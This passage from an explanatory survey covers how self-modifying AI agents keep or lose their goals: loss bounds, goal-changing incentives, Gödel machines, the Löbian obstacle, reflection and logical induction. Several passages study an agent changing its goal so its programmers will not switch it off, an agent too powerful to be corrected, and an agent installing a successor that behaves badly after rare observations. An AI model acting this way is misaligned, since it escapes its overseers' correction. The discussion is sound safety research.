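Rare observations can have a similar effect. With the same figures, the agent could install a successor that, after an observation with a probability of one in a thousand, behaves as badly as possible forever. The expected loss is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which is within the agent's tolerance. Tětek and colleagues give an example of this kind, but their wording has the successor behave badly after the common observation, which would make the loss far exceed ε.

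Agents that optimise perfectly but have imperfect knowledge do not deteriorate in this way. If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its loss from any point onwards is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Neither limit depends on t, nor does the limit for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. In all these cases, self-modification adds no loss beyond what the faulty knowledge would have caused.

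A perfect optimiser accepts only successors that meet its own standard, even if that standard is mistaken. For example, an agent that overestimates the risk of storms will reject any successor that it expects to do worse, so each version passes the mistake unchanged to the next. An imperfect optimiser, however, may accept a successor that is worse by its own standard.

A loss that stays constant may still be large. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 out of 100. The same error in the agent's beliefs could cause a loss of up to 18, and a belief error of 0.01 raises that limit to 99.5. Tětek and colleagues prove that the limit for beliefs is at most twice the true worst case, so small errors in an agent's world model could make it do very badly even if its goal doesn't drift.

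The result also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each modification will install, even though it may be wrong about what it will observe. Everitt and colleagues say this is the assumption they would most like to relax. An engineer who rewrites a large program rarely knows all the effects. An agent that misjudged its own rewrites could install a worse successor by mistake, as an imperfect optimiser might.

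Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and they leave out human correction. They also compare self-modifying agents with fixed agents that stay within ε of optimal at every step. That is reasonable if a fixed agent makes each decision afresh with the same small error, but a single fixed policy could also be written to act well for 688 steps and then badly. Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. Designers who care little about the distant future lose little by their own standards, but if they added discounting only to make the calculation easier, the agent may ruin a future they care about.

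### When changing the goal pays

Omohundro recognised that an agent may gain by changing its goal if others can see the new goal. An agent that visibly comes to value revenge, even when revenge harms it, may deter attackers. He credits the idea to Carl Shulman. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

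*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when an agent would benefit from changing its utility function. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe at least part of its goal. In the paper's example, an AI promises Alice a reward for cooperating. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 paperclips to the AI and the reward uses up 3. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't cooperate, and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly adds a large penalty for breaking promises to its utility function, she cooperates and it ends up with 7 paperclips.

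Threats and payments can also give a system a reason to change its goal. Omohundro suggests that a poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt a new goal. Payments and threats are common wherever agents depend on one another, although Omohundro calls the situations in which a system wants a different goal "rare and artificial".

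The usual reply is that the agent still judges the change by its present goal. The paperclip maximiser accepts the new goal because it expects more paperclips that way. This preserves the premise about how an agent judges changes, but not the conclusion that its goal will survive. A perfectly rational agent can replace its goal if it learns that someone will reward it for doing so. An agent may even want to commit itself before it learns something, as in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a deal that looks good only before a coin lands.

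A series of such changes can remove the original goal almost entirely. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that first gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not switch it off. It then adds the flourishing of humanity to its goal, because people whose interests it ignored would have reason to fear it. After long competition with other AIs, paperclips make up only a small part of its utility function. The AI approved each change according to the goal it had at the time, so it used its original goal to approve only the first.

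Designers could reduce the agent's incentive to change its goal to win trust by giving it other ways to make itself trustworthy, such as enforceable contracts. A reputation for honesty can also help, although Miller and colleagues note that it fails when the agent can gain enough from a single betrayal. They add that others will trust an agent's reputation less if it can change its utility function. For the same reason, adopting a new goal does little to reassure others unless they believe the agent will keep it. The incentive disappears if the agent is so powerful that it need not care how others treat it. Its goal would then be more stable, but no one would be able to correct the agent.

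An agent might also change its goal to save memory. Omohundro notes that if a utility function takes up a lot of memory, the agent may delete parts that it expects never to use. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the conjecture is proved or disproved, the agent can act on the half of its goal that applies, and it would delete the other half only to save space.

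Omohundro considers this case unlikely to matter. A deletion does no harm if the agent is right that it will never need the missing part, but the agent judges this from the information it has at the time. A controller that deleted the score for flooded nights after ten dry years would save almost nothing and would be unprepared for the next storm. The obvious remedy is to give the goal enough memory that the agent never gains by deleting part of it.

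### Systems without a separate goal

All of these arguments assume that the agent has a utility function separate from its beliefs, which many systems lack. Omohundro acknowledges that designers may leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. But he expects a system that can reason about its own future to write the goal down, because it will realise that its later versions will also modify themselves and can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear.

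He also appeals to a theorem from economics. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources for nothing. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they find, but a self-improving system could look for all its own weaknesses and remove them.

This gives such a system a reason to make its preferences consistent, but doesn't determine which consistent preferences it should adopt. The traveller could remove the circle by dropping any one of its three preferences, and each choice would leave it in a different city. Omohundro raises a similar question about a robot that values both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. The answer could depend on what the robot happened to learn before it wrote its goal down.

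Everitt and colleagues observe that every policy is optimal for some utility function, but a function that rates whatever the system already does as optimal would preserve its mistakes along with its aims. The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent already has a utility function, so it does not show that a system would keep a goal it has yet to write down.

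## Requiring a proof before every self-modification

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows exactly which policy each modification will install. An agent without that knowledge could study the code of a proposed rewrite and adopt the rewrite only after proving that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber designed such a system in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

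### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, itself included. The proofs start from axioms that the programmers write into the initial code. These axioms cover:

- how the hardware changes the memory from one step to the next
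- what the memory contains at the start, including the initial program
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each computation costs
- what the programmers know about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function

For the reservoir, the environment axioms might be that the gauge is accurate and that the inflow never exceeds 2.

The searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs. Each has a starting probability P, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every program with P of at least 1/2ⁱ for 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The whole search takes longer than the right program would alone, but only by a fixed factor. That factor can be enormous, though the machine may later rewrite the searcher too.

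Each program also proposes some new code and tries to prove what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

utility of switching to the new code at time t > utility of carrying on unchanged at time t

If a program proves this before time t, the machine waits until t and then transfers control to the new code. The new code can overwrite the rest of the software, including the searcher, the axioms and the utility function. A new utility function must be provably better according to the old one, so the machine cannot adopt a bogus function just because it assigns huge rewards.

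The utility can be an expected value or a worst case. Designers who want an invariant could set the utility to 1 if the level is certain never to exceed 10, and to 0 otherwise. But a machine that was already safe could not improve on 1, so it would never rewrite itself. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with "≥" in place of ">", which would let the machine make any rewrite that it proved to be just as safe.

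Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that, if the target theorem is true, switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. This is because carrying on unchanged includes continuing the search, so the utility of that option already reflects any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. The new code may still be far from the best possible. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. A machine that waited until it had found the perfect route to the supermarket would arrive too late to buy food, so it adopts a rough plan and leaves.

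A Gödel machine rejects any change it cannot prove is beneficial, which may rule out most useful changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent language-model agent, does not require a proof and tests its rewrites instead.

### Observations as premises

The machine adds new information to its proofs with an instruction that turns the present contents of memory into a theorem. The instruction first checks that the memory cell will not change while it is being read. If the gauge reads 9 at noon, the instruction then adds the line "the gauge's memory cell held 9 at noon" to the current proof. The line needs no derivation, because the machine has just read the cell.

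This theorem is true even if the gauge is broken, since it concerns only the memory. To conclude anything about the reservoir, the machine needs the axiom that the gauge is accurate. It can then prove that the level was 9 and that a release of 1 is enough.

If the axiom is false, the machine can prove false things about the world, such as that this release is enough when the true level is 10. It could also prove that a rewrite is an improvement when the rewrite would flood the road. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. That is too weak to guarantee that the rewrite is better, because consistent axioms can be false, and the guarantee holds only if what the machine has proved is true.

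An observation that contradicts an axiom does even more damage. Suppose the axioms limit the inflow to 2 and a meter shows 3. In standard logic, contradictory premises prove every statement, so the machine can now prove the target theorem for any code, including code that never releases water. The proof requirement, its only safeguard, no longer rules out any modification, even though the reading is evidence that the machine's model is wrong.

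Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms can avoid this. If the machine has proved only that the inflow will stay below 2 with a probability of 99.9%, a reading of 3 is unlikely but does not contradict what it proved. The axioms can also allow for a set of probability distributions, so that the machine learns which one fits. But if the true distribution lies outside the set, the machine's estimates of utility may be wrong however much data it collects. It would also struggle to correct its axioms, because it can change one only after proving from its existing axioms that the change is worthwhile.

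### The Löbian obstacle

A successor may later rewrite itself, so the utility of switching to it depends on those later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore argues that a proof of the target theorem covers every later change. This leaves open how the machine could find such a proof before it knows what the later changes will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most natural way to construct such a proof fails.

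They consider an agent that acts only on proof. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Safe(b) be the statement that action b will do no harm. The agent does b only if T proves Safe(b). It now considers building a successor that uses the same T and the same rule, and it reasons as follows:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. Whatever T proves is true.
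3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 also seems harmless, and designers rely on it themselves when they trust the original agent. But the agent must prove line 2 inside T, and Martin Löb's 1955 theorem prevents this. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

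1. L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T can prove that it proves line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), because a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
4. □L → □□L, because T can check any proof of L.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, from line 6 and the choice of L.
8. □L, because line 7 completes a proof of L.
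9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

If the agent could prove "if T proves Safe(b), then b is safe" for every action b, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including releasing nothing when the reservoir is at 10. If it could prove the corresponding claim for every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. A consistent system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

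Löb's theorem does not make T's proofs less reliable. People who reason outside T can trust them, and so can an agent with a stronger system. The agent can also do without line 2 by working out each of the successor's actions in advance and proving each one safe, but then it gains little by building a successor more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude that solution by what they call the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge: an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. In the logic of tiling agents, the builder may prove things about all the actions a successor might take,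 for example that its motors run only when it has a valid proof, but may not rely on knowing which action the successor will choose.

### Successors that can prove less

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+100 can approve a successor that uses T+99. The hundredth successor uses plain T and cannot approve a successor that also uses T.

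An agent that starts with an infinite amount of trust still runs out eventually. It could use a system that contains T+n for every whole number n, but its successor would have to use one particular level, such as T+1,000,000, and the countdown from there is finite. Larger infinities only postpone this, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past the infinite, is finite.

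Each successor also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the monster eventually dies whatever the player does. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for monsters of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the principle that arithmetic's own proofs are true makes the general proof possible. An agent that gave up this principle to build a trustworthy successor would therefore build one that couldn't solve some problems the agent could.

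### Ways round the obstacle

If the rule for acting is loosened so that an action is acceptable when it is safe or when T proves it acceptable, the agent may do anything. Under this definition, T can prove that if T proves an action b acceptable, then b is acceptable. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves b acceptable, whatever b is.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider an endless series of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all at least as strong as T. An agent using T₀ builds and trusts a successor using T₁, which does the same with one using T₂. The approach fails if each system simply has the axiom that the next one's proofs are true. Raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ can prove that its own proofs are true, which makes it inconsistent.

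Their repair attaches a condition to each axiom. System n has the axiom that whatever the next system proves is true, provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular n by calculation, and the check will always succeed if set theory is consistent. But T cannot prove that the check will succeed for every n, and without that proof the index-shifting argument fails. Each agent can then trust a successor whose system is at least as strong as T, however long the chain grows.

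The drawback is that T₀ proves something almost every mathematician thinks is false. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent in the way just described. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent that reasoned with T₀ would be willing to bet on this.

Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, makes the supply of trust explicit. It adds a whole number κ to the language, and the agent knows nothing about its size. The new axiom is:

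if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true

The agent now does b only if it can prove that b is safe for κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same proof system and the same rule. Building the successor takes one safe step. The successor will then act only if it can prove that its action is safe for κ steps. From the existence of such a proof, the builder may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step gives the κ safe steps that the builder needed to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so the proof system never gets weaker.

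An induction shows that the axioms can be true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axiom does not apply, so it cannot be false. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, so is everything the system proves, and that is all the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. Designers can therefore conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. This means the invariant holds forever, because if the reservoir ever rose above 10, it would have to do so at some particular step.

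The agent itself never reaches that conclusion, because it has to reason about one unknown κ. κ also has no clear meaning for an agent, since nothing in its surroundings corresponds to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both constructions as proof that the obstacle is not absolute, but they present neither as a realistic way for an AI to think.

A simpler proposal is to separate the agent from the world. The agent would have to prove that each external action serves its goal, but to change its own program, it would only have to prove that the new program follows the same two rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that an agent is part of the world. If the rules forbid an internal change, the agent could build a machine outside itself to make the change. Even plugging in a new processor moves something across the boundary between the agent and the world.

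A boundary can still work in a narrow setting. Fallenstein's *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* describes Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs and lets users replace its checker. The user must prove that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one would have accepted. The proof need not cover the code that swaps one checker for another, because that code never changes. Like the fixed layer around the reservoir's controller, that code stays safe only as long as nothing can alter it.

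### The procrastination paradox

Parametric polymorphism works for harms that an agent must always avoid, but a task that it must eventually complete causes a different problem. Suppose the reservoir's outlet needs a repair that can be done on any night, and delaying it does no harm. Each night, the agent in charge does the repair unless it can prove that a later agent will do it. It then hands over to an identical successor.

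Tonight's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will either repair the outlet or prove that a later agent will. If it trusts that agent's proofs, it can conclude that the repair will happen tomorrow or later, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the outlet is never repaired.

Yudkowsky described this paradox in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that treat their own future versions as part of the environment. In its logical model, simple designs either cannot trust themselves or trust themselves so much that they put off an important task forever, which is just as dangerous.

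A deadline removes the paradox, because the agent in charge on the last night can't leave the repair to a successor. Requiring the repair within κ steps has a similar effect. Since κ might be 0, no agent can prove that leaving the repair to a successor is good enough, so the first agent does it. Discounting the future should also help, because it makes an early repair worth more than a late one.

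Some readers doubt that the paradox matters, since no real system has infinitely many successors. The usual reply is that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that somebody has to do the repair, so a formal system that doesn't capture this leaves out part of how people reason. The danger is smaller for an invariant, because each agent must keep the level at or below 10 during its own turn and cannot leave that to another agent.

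### Successors that observe what their builders could not

So far the builder and its successor have known the same facts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their logic to environments that are deterministic but partly unknown. In these environments, the same action in the same state always has the same result, but an agent learns about the state only through its sensors. A successor will act on sensor readings that did not exist when its builder approved it.

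The first change is to the rule for acting. The successor may do b on a given reading only if it proves that b is safe when the sensors show that reading. A reservoir controller that reads 9 can release 1, because it can prove that a release of 1 is safe at level 9. The builder doesn't know what the gauge will show, but it can check the successor's reasoning for each of the eleven whole-number readings from 0 to 10. This becomes infeasible as the number of sensors grows, because ten such gauges have about 26 billion possible combinations of readings.

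The builder would do better to reason about all readings at once. It then needs to prove only that the successor records a reading when the world is in the corresponding state, and that the successor's reasoning remains trustworthy after it adds any true reading to its premises. It helps that a proof remains valid when the agent learns more. If the successor has proved that b is safe at level 9, no further true fact can make that proof wrong.

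To state this precisely, the builder has to relate the world, its own description of the world, and the successor's description. Similarly, a programmer may know that the number in a certain variable stands for the water level and that the program treats it that way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff represent the environment as a mathematical object inside set theory. The builder must then prove, for every statement φ about the environment, that if the successor believes its own version of φ, then φ is true in that object.

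When a builder uses set theory to describe what is true in the environment, an agent can trust it only if the agent also believes that set theory has a model, meaning a collection of objects that satisfies its axioms. Set theory cannot prove that it has a model, so the agent needs a stronger system, and the agent that built it needs a stronger one still. This brings back the countdown, in which each agent must use a weaker system than its builder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expect parametric polymorphism to solve this problem too, but they do not give a proof.

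The result shows that the builder can approve a successor that will learn things the builder never knew. But it applies only when the readings are true and the environment fits the builder's description. A faulty gauge would give the successor a false premise, just as it would a Gödel machine.

### Why probability is harder

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call their extension to uncertain environments crude. A logical proof stays valid when new facts arrive, but a judgement about probabilities may not. Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected payout of at least $20. It accepts a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, because the expected payout is $30. If it then learns that the coin landed tails, the payout is only $10 and it should refuse.

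This undermines a useful way to build a reliable agent, in which a part that doesn't need to be trusted suggests actions with proofs, and a small trusted part checks the proofs. In logic, the untrusted part can do no worse than withhold a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing. But with probabilities, it can leave out information about the coin, and the agent will take a bad bet that passed every check.

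To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. Their system also cannot use provisional estimates. If it recorded a quantity as 0.7 in an axiom and later observed 1, it would have to accept that 0.7 = 1. The reservoir's controller must choose how much water to release before the inflow arrives, so it could never act under this rule.

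The agent also uses expected utility crudely. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold can waste a great opportunity. Suppose its threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵ and it finds an action worth 10¹⁶. It may choose a plan with a 30% chance of taking that action, a 60% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units of value. This plan is acceptable because its expected score is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵.

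An agent that switches to any plan better than its current one may stop searching too early. If its current plan is to do nothing about an approaching asteroid, it may switch to a plan that saves a thousand people and then shuts the agent down, even though a longer search would have found a way to save billions. A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with continuing the search, so it would avoid this mistake if it could prove that searching longer was better.

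### Does the obstacle matter?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, argued in an online discussion that ordinary methods for checking programs might be enough. Like the chip designers in Yudkowsky's example, an AI could restrict itself to rewrites that are easy to analyse. It could, for example, sort the states of the world into finitely many groups and assume that one group can lead to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. A computer can then check every path between the groups. Steinhardt also suggested requiring a proof of safety for each rewrite. He found MIRI's argument too abstract, and it conflicted with his own experience of program analysis.

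Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, replied that MIRI had started with the idea of requiring a proof for each rewrite. However, nobody can examine the design of the millionth AI in a chain, because a much more intelligent AI will have created it using principles that do not exist yet. People can still reason that it will be safe if each AI in the chain builds only safe successors. The first AI would need to reason in the same way, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so. Fallenstein admitted that nobody could point to a real AI with this problem, since nobody knew how to write a general AI.

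Steinhardt is right about properties that a fixed test can check directly. The test for a release rule compares the rule with the bound at eleven levels, regardless of how the program that proposed it reasons. But the test will also reject some safe rules. A controller with a better model of the weather might find one of these that releases less water and is just as safe. To use it, the controller would have to replace the test with a more permissive one, and it would then face Fallenstein's problem again.

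Proofs have also become easier to obtain. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider programs that inspect and change themselves. If every change must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even when the meaning of its programming language can change as it runs. Easier proofs make Steinhardt's proposal more practical, but they don't remove the limits that Löb's theorem places on what a system can prove, however much effort goes into the proof.

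Paul Christiano, who helped refine the work on tiling agents, doubts that the problem needs special attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares human values and estimates things as well as people do. He argues that such an AI can estimate the value of building a given successor as it would any other quantity. If it estimates well, it will be suitably careful, and if it needs a better theory of self-modification, it can develop one itself.

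Christiano also expects fewer changes than MIRI does. Ten improvements of 30% each would make an AI almost 14 times as efficient, and by then it would be far better at designing AI than the people who started the process. Earlier versions could monitor later ones. Most bugs would be obvious, and only a rare kind would change a system's goal while leaving it working normally.

This disagreement depends partly on the number of changes. If each change independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 99% for ten changes and below 0.01% for ten thousand. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his own brain that made billions of small changes to itself, and predicted that the copy would either lose its values or stop because it could not be confident enough. Christiano replies to this kind of argument that engineers can test many small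 changes as one package, and that related changes tend to fail together, so the risks do not simply multiply.

Fallenstein came to accept much of Christiano's case. If the first AI has the right values, reasons as well as people do and has a design its makers understand, ten or twenty closely watched improvements have a good chance of going well. Fallenstein still doubted that anyone could know that an AI met these conditions. Testers can check its theorems, but they cannot run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many end well. Formal proofs can justify confidence in situations nobody has tested, so Fallenstein wanted the AI to use something like them for any decision that could be catastrophic.

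Other defenders of the research worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a competence gap, where an AI might become very good at designing AI before it becomes good at judging whether its designs will keep its goals. Christiano thinks this unlikely, because an AI that understands why its successor will be effective should also be able to understand what the successor is trying to do. Today's systems often have uneven abilities, though, so the gap seems a real possibility. A comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues more modestly that whoever builds a safe AI may well solve the Löbian obstacle along the way, but that a precise problem lets researchers test their ideas.

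Christiano's argument assumes an AI that shares human values and makes good estimates, and those are the hardest things to achieve. Even such an AI would not guarantee an invariant, because an AI that weighs risks sensibly will accept some of them. His most useful suggestion is that an agent should treat its own judgement as it would treat a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If it learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49% and also learns that the statement is true, it can change its mind. Such an agent never needs to prove that all its conclusions are true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile.

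## Trusting a successor that will know more

An agent that reasons in probabilities can trust a successor only if it expects the successor to have sound beliefs and to act on them as the agent would now wish. The second condition is needed because an agent can fully trust its future beliefs and still want to prevent its future actions.

### The reflection principle

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated a condition for trusting one's own later beliefs, which he called reflection:

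P(A, given that I will later give A the probability r) = r

Someone who learns only that tomorrow they will give rain a probability of 70% should give it 70% today.

The reservoir's controller satisfies this condition if it updates by Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability of 0.2 for a storm. The barometer falls on 24% of evenings, and the probability then rises to 0.7. On the other 76% it drops to 0.032 / 0.76, or about 0.042. Weighted by how often they occur, the two results average out to the starting figure:

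0.24 × 0.7 + 0.76 × 0.042 = 0.2

The controller expects the barometer reading to change its estimate, but it expects the change to average zero. If it expected the estimate to rise or fall on average, the controller could make that adjustment immediately, without waiting for the reading.

Suppose a bug makes the controller overreact, so that a falling barometer raises the probability to 0.9. The average is now 0.248, and the controller can foresee that its belief will rise for no good reason. Van Fraassen defended his principle by showing that an agent in this position will accept bets that lose money for certain. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a storm. Today the controller will agree to sell one for $70 on any evening when the barometer falls, because it considers that price fair. When the barometer does fall, the controller will pay $90 to buy the ticket back, so it loses $20 whatever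 the weather. A small side bet on the barometer makes it lose on the other evenings too.

This bug does no harm at the reservoir, because the controller releases water whenever the probability is above 0.4. A different bug might raise the probability to 0.5 whenever the barometer stayed steady. The controller would then release water every night, which is worth 6 a night instead of 8.72. A controller that foresaw this would have good reason to repair its update rule. Even disconnecting the barometer and holding the water every night, which is worth 8 a night, would be better than keeping the bug.

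A reasoner should sometimes violate the principle. David Christensen (1991), in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs*, imagines a drug that convinces people they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that they will be able to fly just because they will soon be sure of it. William Talbott (1991), in *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that people forget. Someone who is certain they ate spaghetti tonight may be unsure of it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

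Machines can fail in the same ways. Suppose the power company will show the controller only the records of dry nights, and the controller's successor won't know that anyone selected them. The present controller should not defer to its successor's beliefs. Similarly, an agent that deferred to a successor with a tampered barometer would adopt the successor's errors in advance. The reflection principle is therefore better treated as a test of a successor than as a rule that every rational agent must satisfy.

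### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

To use the principle, an agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs, and these can lead to paradox. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below 1", and suppose the agent is certain of every true statement about its own probabilities. If it gives G a probability below 1, then G is true, so the agent must be certain of G and give it a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 1, it must be certain that it does, which contradicts G, so it must give G a probability of 0.

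*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, 2013) avoids the paradox by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. These bounds can be as close to the true value as the agent likes, but it need not be certain of the value itself.

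Under this weaker rule, G can have a probability of 1. For any number below 1, such as 0.999, the agent is then certain that its probability for G is higher. But the rule never requires it to be certain that the probability is exactly 1, so it can consistently believe G, the claim that this probability is below 1. The agent is wrong about its own probability, but by less than any positive number. Christiano and his colleagues prove that probabilities of this kind exist for a whole language, including sentences about the probabilities themselves, but no computer could calculate them.

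### Learning by thinking longer

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, describes an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, then change this to nearly 0 or 1 once it has had time to work out the digit.

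The logical induction algorithm treats each probability as a market price. Each day, it sets prices for tickets that pay 1 if a statement is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues explain that ordinary betting arguments assume the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. That assumption is hard to apply when one person has calculated for longer than the other, so logical induction requires only that beliefs not be easy to exploit.

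Garrabrant and his co-authors prove several results about what an inductor believes about its own later prices. In the long run it expects no net change in them, as a Bayesian would. Their self-trust theorem is close to van Fraassen's principle. For a statement φ, a probability p and a later day m, it is roughly

P today (φ, given that P on day m (φ) is above p) ≥ p

If an inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9, it will give φ a probability of at least about 0.9 now. It can do this without knowing how the later calculation will go.

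The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would allow the paradoxes again. Let φ be the sentence "on day m, the inductor's price for φ will be below 0.5". If the price is above 0.5, φ is false, and an agent that trusted the price would be wrong. With a gradual threshold, a price only just above 0.5 hardly counts as above it. The inductor keeps its price for such sentences so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can profit from them.

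The theorem also has limits that matter for safety. It guarantees the inequality only as the number of days goes to infinity, with no bound on when the inequality will be close to true. The guarantee is also weak for unlikely events, because the exact version multiplies both sides by the probability of the condition. If that probability is 0.001, an error of 0.001 is enough to make the inequality hold whatever the inductor's other probabilities are.

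In this setting, an inductor learns only what could be calculated from information it already had, so it gains no new information in the strict sense. A real successor learns from its sensors as well as from longer calculation, and its builder needs to trust both. The theorem also covers only beliefs, and an agent that fully trusts its successor's beliefs may still object to the successor's decisions.

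### When an observation gives a reason to rewrite

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) shows how this can happen. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules in advance.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

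½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, an agent is asked to pay $10. If it lands tails, the agent receives $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, while being one that refuses is worth nothing. But once the agent sees heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing, since the $100 was only available after tails. An agent that updates on what it sees will therefore refuse. If it can rewrite itself before the toss, it should make itself pay after heads and be willing to spend up to $45 on the change.

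The agent's beliefs satisfy the reflection principle, its goal is constant, and it makes no calculation errors. It still wants to change its later decision because the observation will make its later self stop caring about what happens after tails.

Perfect predictors don't exist, but programs that can read one another's code may come close. Suppose a storm will hit one of two neighbouring valleys, each with a probability of 50%. The dam that stays dry can take the other's overflow, which loses it 1 and saves the other 10. The neighbouring operator has read the controller's program and will help only if the program would have helped in the opposite case. Before the storm, a program that helps is worth 4.5 more on average than one that doesn't. Once the storm has hit the neighbour's valley, the controller loses 1 by helping and gains nothing.

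Demski and colleagues give threats as another example. An agent may want others to believe that it will retaliate if they break a contract, because that would deter them. Once they have broken it, retaliating would only leave the agent worse off, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will not retaliate. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does not have this problem, because its environment responds only to what it does, not to what it would have done.

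### Updateless decision theory

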